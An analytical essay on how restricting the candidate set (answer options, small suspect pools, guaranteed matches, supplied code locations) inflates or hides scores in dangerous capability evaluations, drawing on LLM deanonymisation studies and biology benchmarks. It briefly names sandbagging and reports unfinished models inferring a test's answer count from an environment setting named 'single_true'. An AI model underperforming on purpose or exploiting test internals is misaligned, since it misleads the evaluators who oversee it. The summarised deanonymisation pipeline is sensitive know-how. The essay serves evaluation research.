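# Candidate-set assumptions in dangerous capability evaluations

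## What a candidate set is and how a test comes to have one

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm. The best-known subjects are cyberattacks and biological weapons, and another is identifying who wrote an anonymous text. The evaluator gives the model a task, grades the result and reports a score.

Developers use these scores to make decisions. Several have published policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards or limits apply. Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey from the research group GovAI, describes how evaluations before release inform whether to deploy a model, under what conditions,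 and how to design its safeguards. Concern about a threshold can also slow a model's development long before release. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI was pausing some work on its upcoming Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence as preliminary.

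Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, also use scores. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note that these arguments often assume that a model which shows no dangerous ability under test probably cannot do the corresponding harm. They consider this assumption weak, because nobody can be sure that a test has revealed everything a model can do. They do think each success sets a lower bound on what the model can do. But that bound holds for the task as the evaluator posed it. If the evaluator supplied the one file that contained the flaw, success shows that the model can spot a flaw in that file. An attacker who has to search the whole program may get much less out of the model.

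### Five ways to narrow a task

The file in that example is a candidate set, which is the set of answers, people, places in code, targets or routes to which a test restricts the model, either explicitly or through its design. In a closed-world evaluation, the evaluator fixes the candidate set and makes sure it contains the right answer. In an open-world evaluation, the model must find the candidates itself, and there may be no right answer.

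Evaluators narrow a task in five main ways.

- They show the answer options. A biology question comes with four answers, and the model picks one.
- They keep the pool small. On real traffic from the anonymity network Tor, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, identified visits to websites with more than 95% accuracy when they monitored five popular sites, and less than 80% when they monitored 25.
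- They guarantee that the answer is present. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 accounts on the forum Hacker News, and every profile's owner had an account in the pool.
- They supply the location or the flaw. The model receives the vulnerable function, or a description of what is wrong with it, and never has to search the rest of the program.
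- They set a task that they know to be solvable and count only listed outcomes. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a security puzzle with a hidden string to retrieve, the grader accepts that string and nothing else.

A test can have one of these restrictions without the others. A pool of 89,000 accounts is large, but it still contains every answer. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave their agent no pool and had it search the web for the people behind 338 Hacker News profiles. The agent had to find its own candidates, as in an open-world evaluation, but the researchers had picked users who linked to a LinkedIn page, so every search had a correct answer.

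The restrictions also affect scores in different directions. Showing the options or supplying the file makes a task easier, but a fixed list of accepted outcomes can hide ability, because a model gets no credit for finding a real flaw that isn't on the list.

The restrictions exist mostly because somebody has to grade the answers. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, observe that benchmarks favour tasks that evaluators can specify precisely and grade automatically. Such a task needs an answer key, the list of outcomes that the grader accepts as correct. Lermen and colleagues ran a test without one, in which an agent used partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists to search the web for their names. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they concede that nobody can fully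 verify that figure. To get firmer numbers, they took people who had publicly linked their own accounts, removed the identifying details and measured how often the model recovered the link. The known links gave them an answer key but also confined the test to a closed world.

Kapoor and colleagues use "open-world evaluation" differently, to mean long, messy tasks in realistic settings, which people assess by reading the agent's logs. In their first case, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. By the definition above, that task was fairly closed, because the agent had a precisely specified goal and the evaluators knew that it could be achieved.

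### Where the terms come from

Logicians and database researchers have long argued over how to interpret missing information in a record. *ClosureBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of reasoning, cites work going back to 1978 and gives the example of a record that shows a piece of software passed its tests but doesn't mention whether anyone approved its release. The closed-world assumption treats the missing approval as a refusal, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. A closed-world evaluation applies the closed-world assumption to answers, treating any answer outside the candidate set as nonexistent.

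The idea of testing for the difference comes from computer vision. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues complained that almost all experiments in their field were "closed set", meaning that every class of object in the test had already appeared in training. In real use, a recogniser also encounters objects from other classes. Their example is a system trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds. It draws a boundary between the known classes and labels everything on one side "dog", however far that thing lies from any dog in the training data. It will probably label a raccoon "dog" too. Moving the boundary does not solve this problem, so they required that a recogniser be able to reject an input as unknown.

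They also proposed a measure of how far a problem departs from the closed case:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are the ones that the system has to identify. With ten classes in each role, openness is 1 − √(20 ÷ 20), or zero. If the test contains 90 classes while the system still knows ten and looks for ten, openness rises to 1 − √(20 ÷ 100), or about 55%. For almost any unconstrained problem, they argue, the figure can approach 100%. The formula does not apply neatly to language models, which have no countable list of training classes, but they still need a way to answer "none of these". *Learning and the Unknown*, a later survey, warns that rejecting the inputs a system is unsure about is not enough, because an unfamiliar input can still produce a confident answer.

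Biometrics researchers had developed a similar idea ten years earlier, with more useful mathematics. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics* (Grother, Micheals and Phillips, 2003), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the watch list as the general case. A camera records a stream of faces, only some of which belong to people on the list. The system compares each face with everyone on the list and raises an alarm if the best score reaches a threshold t. Two rates describe its performance. The detection and identification rate is the share of listed people whom the system identifies correctly with a score of at least t. The false alarm rate is the share of unlisted people whose best score reaches t.

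Lowering the threshold t raises both the false alarm rate and the detection and identification rate. Grother and colleagues show that as t falls without limit, the false alarm rate goes to 1 and the detection and identification rate becomes the ordinary closed-set identification rate. A closed-set score therefore describes a system that would raise a false alarm for every person who isn't enrolled, but was tested only on people who are.

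Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that a police face search always returns a top match, even when the database holds no picture of the person. The top match is then somebody else, and false arrests have followed. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of people not in the database whom a system still matches to someone. NIST distinguishes an investigation mode, in which human examiners go through perhaps dozens of faces on a candidate list, from an identification mode, which uses a high threshold and returns very few names. The most accurate algorithms in one mode were not the most accurate in the other.

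### A line-up of ten

In a police line-up, for example, a witness looks at ten suspects, who may or may not include the culprit. The witness can name the culprit, name an innocent person or decline to name anyone. Declining, called abstention, is correct when the culprit is absent and a miss when the culprit is present.

Calculating rates requires more than one line-up, so suppose the witness views 100, each for a different crime, and the culprit is present in 60. In those 60, the witness names the culprit 42 times, names an innocent person three times and abstains 15 times. In the other 40, the witness names someone five times and abstains 35 times.

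Lermen and colleagues define precision as the share of answers given that are correct, and recall as the share of findable answers that are found. The witness made 50 accusations and 42 were right, so precision is 84%. There were 60 findable answers, so recall is 42 out of 60, or 70%. The FPIR is five out of 40, or 12.5%.

A closed-world evaluation would leave out the 40 line-ups without a culprit. Recall would stay at 70%, but precision would rise to 42 out of 45, about 93%, even though the witness had done nothing differently. Precision depends on the share of line-ups that contain the culprit, which is called the matchable fraction, written π, and is 0.6 in the full set. If the police insisted that the witness always pick someone, the 40 line-ups without a culprit would produce 40 false accusations, and a test made up only of the other 60 would record none of them.

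A more cautious witness makes fewer accusations, and usually a larger share of them are correct. To compare two witnesses fairly, an evaluator can fix precision and compare recall. Recall at 90% precision is the share of the 60 culprits a witness catches when cautious enough that nine in ten accusations are correct.

### What the evaluator assumes about the attacker

Test scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to candidate sets. Contamination means that the questions or close paraphrases of them leaked into the training data, so the model may be remembering the answers. Sandbagging means that the model deliberately underperforms, for instance because it recognises a test of its hacking ability. Weak elicitation means that the evaluator fails to bring out the model's full ability. In a comparison that Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one kind of memory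 flaw, then 71% on a single attempt after other researchers built better supporting software around it. A candidate set can distort a score even when none of these three problems is present.

Every candidate set rests on an assumption about what the attacker already knows. A pool of suspects is realistic for an employer who knows that one of forty staff wrote an anonymous complaint. A supplied code location is realistic for an attacker who has read a published patch, which shows the lines the maintainers changed, and who targets machines that have not been updated with it. Someone with neither the staff list nor the patch faces a different and usually much longer task, so the score from the narrowed test is a poor guide to how well that person would do.

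Website fingerprinting researchers have already had this argument. In that attack, an eavesdropper who cannot read a Tor user's encrypted traffic tries to identify the page being visited by comparing the traffic's pattern with recordings of known pages. By 2014 the best published attacks were right more than 90% of the time when the user was assumed to visit one of only 100 pages. In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) objected that such assumptions "give unrealistic advantages to the adversary". In a record they examined of real people's browsing, the home pages of the 100 most popular sites made up less than 5% of the record, and about 45% came from other sites.

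Juarez and colleagues report that the attack researchers defended their figures as an upper bound and said that some particular attacker might meet the conditions. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* describes the situation that the closed world is meant to simulate, in which people use Tor to view only a small set of censored pages. The researchers' defence seems fair, but an evaluator who relies on it has to say who the attacker is. Juarez and colleagues, for example, distinguish an eavesdropper with a single victim, who may know enough about that person to copy the victim's set-up and train the attack on it, from an internet provider that watches thousands of customers and has to use one attack on all of them.

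Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make a related criticism of AI hacking tests in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argue that a capability score is not an estimate of risk until someone has also asked which attackers would use the capability, what it would save them and how much damage they could do. They point out that language models write fluent phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing between 2022 and 2023. One explanation they consider is that writing the emails was never what limited scammers. What a capability would save an attacker also matters for tests that supply the flaw's location. A test that starts from the right file leaves out the slowest part of the work if the attacker would otherwise spend weeks searching a large program, but very little if the attacker already has the patch.

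## How the size of the pool changes an identification result

A pool of suspects is the easiest of these restrictions to study, because an evaluator can enlarge the pool and measure again. Suppose an attacker has an anonymous account and a pool of K named people, one of whom owns it. The attacker's system scores how well each person fits the account and picks the highest scorer. To come first, the true owner has to outscore K − 1 rivals. If the owner beats each rival with probability q, and the contests are independent of one another, the chance of coming first is

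q^(K − 1)

With q = 0.99, the owner comes first 91% of the time among 10 candidates, 37% among 100, and about 0.004% among 1,000. If real systems behaved like this, a good score with ten candidates would not predict performance on a forum with a thousand members.

### Why real scores fall more slowly

The formula gives every owner the same q, but some people are much more distinctive than others. Few people share the profile of a lighthouse keeper who collects fountain pens, while thousands share that of a programmer who likes football. Suppose half the owners have q = 0.9999 and the other half have q = 0.9801, which keeps the average at 0.99. Among 10 candidates, the system identifies 92% of this mixed group, about the same as before. Among 1,000 candidates, the less distinctive half have practically no chance of ranking first, but the more distinctive half still do so 90% of the time, so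 the system identifies 45% of people overall.

*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) proves the general result. Each query has its own q, the probability that the correct candidate outscores a random rival, and the expected accuracy with K candidates is the average of q^(K − 1) over all queries. As K grows, the most distinctive people contribute nearly all of that average. Averaging q first and then raising it to the power K − 1 gives too low a figure. The proof assumes that the rivals are random draws from one population and that the system scores each candidate separately. A language model that reads several candidates side by side breaks the second assumption, so the theorem is only a guide for such systems.

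In authorship attribution, the task of choosing a text's author from a list, a method can rank the true author higher on average but put them first less often. In Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, one of the new methods identified the right author of a corporate email 23.7% of the time, against 17.8% for an older method called STAR. Yet STAR ranked the true author slightly higher on average, at 0.85 against 0.83 on a scale where 1 is the top place. The average rank is close to an average of q, which does not measure how often the true author comes first.

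Each person also has a rough limit, a pool size of about 1 ÷ (1 − q), above which identification usually fails. The limit is about 100 for someone with q = 0.99 and about 10,000 for someone with q = 0.9999. Accuracy at a given pool size is therefore roughly the share of people whose limit is above that size. If each tenfold increase in pool size pushes the same number of people past their limit, accuracy falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the pool size, a pattern known as log-linear. Whether this happens depends on how distinctiveness varies across the population.

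### Matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts

Lermen and colleagues measured the decline with a four-stage system based on language models, using their 987 LinkedIn profiles and the pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

1. Extract: a language model condenses each Hacker News user's comments, stories and bio into a short biography, and does the same for the LinkedIn profile.
2. Search: another model converts each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The system retrieves the 100 accounts whose embeddings lie closest to the profile's.
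3. Reason: Grok 4.1 Fast reads this shortlist and picks one account or none. GPT-5.2 then checks the chosen pair.
4. Calibrate: GPT-5.2 states how confident it is, and the system answers only above a threshold.

To vary the pool, the researchers drew smaller samples from the 89,000 accounts. These are their figures for recall at 90% precision, with the last three rows projected from the others:

| Accounts in the pool | All four stages | Search alone |
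|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 10 million (projected) | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| 100 million (projected) | 27.4% | 0.0% |

The share of people the full system finds falls by only 13 points as the pool grows from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts. If every owner had the same q, a system that found 68.3% of people among 1,000 accounts would find practically nobody among 89,000. The reasoning stage also helps more in a larger pool, adding 8 points to the search result among 100 accounts and almost 29 among 89,000.

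The paper gives two recall figures for the full pool at 99% precision, 33.0% in the pool-size experiment and 45.1% in the main comparison of methods. These belong to separate series, so taking the start of a decline from one and the end from the other would give a false slope. (The 45.1% recall projected for one million accounts is a third quantity, at 90% precision.) At 90% precision the two series nearly agree, at 55.2% and 54.2%. The gap at 99% probably reflects small numbers. A recall of 45.1% means 445 correct matches, and 99% precision then allows only four wrong ones, so one or two confident mistakes can change the result substantially.

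The researchers also made test cases by splitting single Reddit accounts in two. In the first experiment, they took 9,781 people who discussed films in the large forum r/movies and in at least one of five smaller film forums. The system had to link the two halves using only each person's opinions on films. Recall at 90% precision was 8.5% overall, 3.1% for people who had mentioned just one film in both halves, and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. The pool was the same for everybody, so these differences directly show how much q varies between people.

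The second experiment used comments from 5,000 users, split by date with a one-year gap between the halves, and added 5,000 other accounts to the pool as distractors. Its calibration stage was a tournament in which a model repeatedly judged which of two proposed matches was more plausible. Recall reached 67.3% at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99% precision. The tournament needs a large batch of targets, so someone trying to identify a single person could not use it.

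As with the LinkedIn profiles, each query in these Reddit runs had a true match in the pool.

### How far to trust the projections

The projected figures for the full system come from a straight line:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(K)

Each tenfold increase in the pool's size lowers the result by about nine points. The line fits well, passing within three and a half points of all six measured results. But one million accounts is 11 times the largest pool in the test, and 100 million is more than 1,100 times that pool.

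One problem is that the line combines pools where the search stage can miss the true match with pools where it can't. With 10 or 100 accounts, the shortlist of 100 contains the whole pool. In larger pools, the search stage can leave the true match off the shortlist, and later stages can't recover it. A line fitted only to the four pools of 1,000 or more would give 49% at one million and 35% at 100 million, higher than the published projections. A defensible change in the choice of points therefore moves the 100-million result by eight percentage points, though that isn't a reason to prefer the higher figures. No fit to these data can show how often the true match would still make a shortlist of 100 out of 100 million.

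The zeros for search alone are also an artifact of the line. At ten million accounts the formula gives about −2%, which the table reports as zero because recall can't be negative. In practice, search would presumably still find a few very distinctive people.

In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) used 476 curves to study how pool size affects identification accuracy in general. They found that straight lines and other simple fits can badly overestimate or underestimate accuracy. In their example, a technique is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000. A log-linear fit predicts 61% among 10,000 people, while their own model, which allows for different shapes of decline, predicts about 21%.

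Even that model makes large errors when extrapolating to much larger pools. For techniques that use machine learning to match noisy data such as faces, texts and movements, its typical error was 10 percentage points when the real pool was ten times the largest one tested, and 18 points when it was a hundred times larger. How accuracy falls as the pool grows also varies a lot by technique. In the forecasts, identification by writing style fails quickly beyond a few hundred or a thousand people, while one face recogniser would still pick out 62% of people from everybody on Earth. *Expanding the attack surface*, which matched people by their locations and grocery shopping, found a slow decline but needed a cubic curve in the logarithm of the pool size to describe it.

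The 89,000 accounts were roughly all the active users of Hacker News, so a pool of 100 million would have to include people from elsewhere. Many of them would be easy to rule out because they have nothing to do with software, so recall might fall more slowly than the extrapolated line shows.

The figure for one million accounts therefore seems a reasonable guess, give or take ten points or more, but the figure for 100 million is little more than an illustration. Lermen and colleagues also project about 35% recall at one million accounts for the Reddit users split by date. They base this on three pool sizes and describe it as a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error. It implies that recall falls by roughly 16 points each time the pool grows tenfold, nearly twice the rate for Hacker News, so the slope from one site is a poor guide to the slope for another.

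### Searching the web with no pool

When an agent searches the open web, there is no pool size K to report. Lermen and colleagues tested an agent this way on 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, for a precision of 90%, and abstained on nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Comparing 67% on the whole web with 55.2% among 89,000 accounts doesn't show whether removing the pool made the task harder, because the tests differ in too many other ways. The agent started from a Hacker News profile and looked for a person, whereas the matching system started from a LinkedIn profile and looked for an account. The agent could also follow up clues and check one candidate after another. A commercial search engine did much of the narrowing, so the researchers could not separate the model's contribution from the engine's. The agent has no threshold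 to adjust, so it produces a single pair of recall and precision figures, which can't be compared with the matching system's result at 99% precision.

Smaller runs on Reddit users gave lower scores. The agent named 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong names. It named nine of 36 people who had asked for career advice in a software engineering forum, with one wrong name. The web was equally large in both cases, but the career posts mostly discussed generic software topics, and many contained little that pointed to one person once the researchers had removed direct identifiers.

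The best-known attack of this kind used interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, including 125 with scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) first had a model pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned a published work. An agent then searched the web for that work and rated its confidence in each candidate. Li repeated the search until no new matches with "very high" confidence appeared. Seven interviews had a match with that rating, and Li confirmed six of them by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen and colleagues later used the same set of 125 scientists, selecting the 33 who had talked about past research.

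Six is 25% of 24 but about 5% of 125, and either figure could be called the success rate. The attack also found publications, which identify one person only if they have a single author, as a thesis does. A paper with several authors leaves several candidates. In the seventh case, the scientist's paper was probably still under review, so the agent found earlier papers by an overlapping group of authors, and Li did not count the case.

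Lermen and colleagues report matching nine scientists, 50% more than Li's six. But both teams judged their own matches by hand, and the difference is only three people.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. In the closed test, an agent received a few of one Netflix user's film ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and had to find that user among 1,000 anonymous records. With two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a method designed for this task. With eight ratings, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

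In the open tests, the agent had only the web. It made ten identifications that the researchers could confirm from 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, six from the Anthropic interviews, and one from 30 ChatGPT conversations. Li also identified six people from the Anthropic interviews, but nobody can tell whether they are the same six. Ko and colleagues report counts rather than rates because they don't know how many of the people could have been found. That seems right, since they chose the 40 histories from about 1.6 million because the searches kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so ten out of 40 is not an estimate of the risk to an ordinary AOL user.

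### People who had already named themselves

The choice of test subjects weakens the Hacker News figures more than the length of the projection does. The people Lermen and colleagues tested had publicly linked their own accounts, so they had little reason to be careful about what they wrote. The researchers had a model delete names, web addresses, social media handles and software project names, but it left in employers, universities, named colleagues and local businesses. Someone trying to stay anonymous might never have mentioned these.

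The researchers accept that their recall is probably too high for this reason. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to other users, because a well-calibrated attacker who finds less evidence will abstain. That is plausible, but precision also depends on the number of correct answers. If the web agent correctly identified only a quarter as many people in a group of careful users, but still gave 25 wrong names, it would have 56 right answers and its precision would fall from 90% to 69%.

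The split Reddit accounts avoid the problem of people who had named themselves, but they have their own bias, because two halves of one account are likely to resemble each other more than a person's professional account resembles a secret one. The experiment that split accounts by date also required at least 200 comments over at least three years, which excludes anyone who opened an account to make a single complaint.

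The interviewed scientists are the group most like real targets, because they had not linked the transcripts to their names. The agent identified 27% of the 33 scientists, compared with 67% of the Hacker News users. The bias and the different kind of text may each explain some of that gap. Nobody has measured recall on a large group of people who were trying to hide, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so without exposing them.

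### Taking out the lucky guesses

With a very small pool the score has a different problem, because blind guessing already does well. A guesser is right one time in K. (The ranking formula agrees. If a system scores at random, q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of q^(K − 1) is then exactly 1/K.)

A simple correction removes this. Suppose a model truly recognises a share s of the authors and guesses blindly at the rest. Its accuracy will be s + (1 − s)/K. Solving for s gives

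s = (accuracy − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

A score of zero means no better than guessing, and 100% means always right.

In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) gave three fairly small open models a blog post and a list of author labels, with no sample of any candidate's writing. The best model, Gemma, was right 43.3% of the time with three authors and 8.0% with 15, so raw accuracy fell by more than four fifths as the pool grew. Guessing would have scored 33.3% and 6.7%, so the scores corrected for chance are only 15% and 1.4%.

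Even the 15% may be luck. The test with three authors used 30 posts, and Gemma got 13 right, where random guessing would average ten. Guessing would get 13 or more right about one time in six. The other two models, Mixtral and Qwen, each scored 30.0%, slightly worse than guessing. Habib and colleagues call the results close to chance, and it's hard to see how they could have been otherwise, since the labels contained no information about how anybody writes.

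The correction also changes how results from different tests compare. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), a model saw a paper's title and abstract, chose among five possible authors, and was right 42.3% of the time. In another part of their study, Habib and colleagues gave the models one writing sample from each of ten authors, and Qwen's best score was again 43.3%.

| Test | Candidates | Accuracy | Blind guess | After correction |
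|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habib and colleagues, labels only (Gemma) | 3 | 43.3% | 33.3% | 15.0% |
| The same | 5 | 28.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| The same | 10 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| The same | 15 | 8.0% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* | 5 | 42.3% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Habib and colleagues, with writing samples (Qwen) | 10 | 43.3% | 10.0% | 37.0% |

Correcting for guessing turns three scores of about 43% into 15%, 28% and 37%, because the pools differ in size. The double-blind review study compares its model with people, who were right 11% of the time, well below the 20% expected from guessing. Outperforming them is therefore weak evidence of skill.

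Results from large pools hardly need correcting for chance, since a blind guess among 1,000 people is right 0.1% of the time. Recall at 90% precision hardly needs the correction either, even in a pool of ten, because blind guesses there are right only 10% of the time, well below the required precision.

Small models' failure with meaningless labels should not reassure anyone about the strongest models. A month later, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text with no candidate list, writing samples or web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from the machine-learning conference ICML 2020, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more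 than 500 times in the past year. There are so many possible names that chance can explain almost none of these correct answers.

Accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing had been in the model's training data and on how much reasoning the model did. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory alone can't explain their matches, because more reasoning improved them. They may be right, but Desai and colleagues show that reasoning and memory can both matter at once. The result also means that some targets are easier to identify than others even in a test with no candidate list. The model can only name people it has come across, so the 55% figure is a poor guide to the risk for somebody who has published almost nothing.

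## Answer options in biology knowledge tests

Many tests of biology knowledge give the model four answers and guarantee that one is right. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for novices is practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment failed, so it asks the model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures and compares the results with scientists' scores. But a novice with a failed experiment has no list of four explanations to choose from, so a test that supplies such a list may overstate how much the model would help.

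### How a visible list helps

With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. The usual correction for chance accounts for this only if the model guesses blindly on every question it can't answer. But a model can often rule out some options. Suppose it can answer 30 questions out of 100 without seeing the options, can rule out two wrong options in another 40, and guesses blindly on the last 30. It will score 30 + 20 + 7.5, or about 58%. Correcting for chance lowers this to 43%, which is still well above the 30% it would score without the options.

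The wording of the options can also give the answer away. Question writers may qualify the correct answer more carefully than the wrong ones, which makes it longer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option was right 46% of the time on WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option biology questions. In other tests, the wrong options resemble one another and the right one stands out.

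A model may also recognise an answer that it could not have recalled. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a question where DeepSeek v3 picked the correct option but gave a wrong answer when it saw only the question. Either recognition or a cue in the options could explain this. Recognition is real knowledge, and someone who already had a short list of likely causes could use it by pasting the list into the chat.

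### Scores without the question

Researchers can test how much the options reveal about the correct answer by hiding the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Adding more options did not solve the problem. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, raised the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong answers. Random guessing scores 10% on MMLU-Pro, but the small model scored 41% without seeing the question. After correction for chance, its score rose from 19% on MMLU to 34% on MMLU-Pro, presumably because the machine-written answers were easy to tell apart from the human-written ones.

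These figures measure how much information the options contain, and a model that sees the whole question may not use that information. Without the special training, the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

WMDP-Bio has the same weakness. It is the biology part of the 2024 WMDP benchmark, and its questions cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. O'Brien and colleagues showed three open models the options without the questions, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three were right on the same 405 questions. Random guessing would make all three right on about 20 questions, and models with these scores whose correct answers were independent of each other would all be right on about 179. Much of what gives the answers away must therefore be concentrated in particular questions, where different models can all detect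 it.

The researchers removed those 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust set. They also made a fill-in version, known as a cloze test, from 1,076 of the original questions. These are their results for some small open models:

| Model | All questions | Robust set | Fill-in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 53.7% | 38.1% |
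| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

The drop from the first column to the second is an imperfect measure of the effect of cues. A model that knows biology can sometimes spot the only option that is a true statement, or work out what the missing question must have been. Removing the 405 questions therefore also removes some that the models answered from knowledge. The remaining questions still contain cues that only one or two of the three models picked up.

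Despite its name, the fill-in version still uses a candidate set, and the model never writes an answer. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusts for length and takes the most probable, so a blind guess is still right 25% of the time. This version also keeps the questions with giveaway options, so the last two columns of the table cover different questions.

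Chandak and colleagues give another reason to be careful with the fill-in method. On maths problems, they checked how well several test formats agreed with strict marking of the model's written answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26 and the fill-in method only 0.07. Llama's 26-point drop may therefore be due as much to the scoring method as to the options.

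O'Brien and colleagues needed these repaired versions to test whether they had kept models from learning about biological threats. They had trained the models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to such threats. With the strictest filter, a model still scored 39.9% on all of WMDP-Bio, but this need not reflect leftover knowledge, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The same model scored 34.7% on the robust set and no better than chance on the fill-in version. A developer who had used only the original test would have concluded that the filter worked much less well than it probably did.

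WMDP now has little use for measuring what the strongest models can do. A model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, scored 72% in 2025, and WMDP is not among the four tests that OpenAI uses for its High threshold.

### Judging every statement

One of those four tests is a version of the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists between four and ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

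Guessing rarely succeeds on questions that ask which of several statements are true. Each statement is either true or false, so n statements allow 2ⁿ combinations. If at least one statement is true, 2ⁿ − 1 possible answers remain. The chance of guessing right is therefore one in 15 with four statements, one in 31 with five, and one in 1,023 with ten.

These odds depend on the model having no information about how many statements are true. OpenAI ran into this problem with a different test, which it has since retired. The model received five designed proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Only one ever did, but this wasn't in the instructions. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred it from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". That information improves a guesser's odds of naming the exact set from one in 31 to one in five.

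Giving credit only when every statement is judged correctly also widens the gaps between test-takers' scores. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all n right is pⁿ. SecureBio's 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 55.8%. If every question had five statements, those scores would correspond to judging about 74% and 89% of individual statements correctly. Astra is clearly ahead, but scoring two and a half times the experts' average doesn't mean it knows two and a half times as much.

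The statements are still visible, so the model can still recognise an explanation it would not have thought of. Chandak and colleagues used the maths problems to test a related format, in which a model judged each option separately and had to get all of them right. The model's overall score was about 50%, close to the 52% it got for written answers. But agreement on individual problems was only 0.43, so the format often gave the wrong result on whether the model could solve a particular problem. The experiment used a small model and didn't involve virology, so it's only indirect evidence about SecureBio's test.

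Scores on the virology test also come from different sets of questions. OpenAI used 322 questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full test of 279 questions and reports results only for the 107 that don't need an image. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107.

### Taking the options away

The alternative is to show the model only the question and have it write an answer. Chandak and colleagues did this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. A second model compared each answer with the correct one, a method they call answer matching. Scores fell by more than 20% across the models they tested, and the best model reached 60%. The models' ranking also changed.

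Bad grading is unlikely to explain that fall. The researchers used only the 126 questions that two people had judged specific enough to have a single correct answer, and the best grading models agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other. But the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the fall may be larger or smaller for current ones.

The best-known biology test without answer options is OpenAI's rewrite of ProtocolQA. Each question in the original, from the research organisation FutureHouse, presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, describes the failed result and offers several possible fixes. OpenAI turned 108 of these questions into short-answer ones and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. It set its mark at 54%, the scientists' 80th-percentile score. Astra scored 41.4%.

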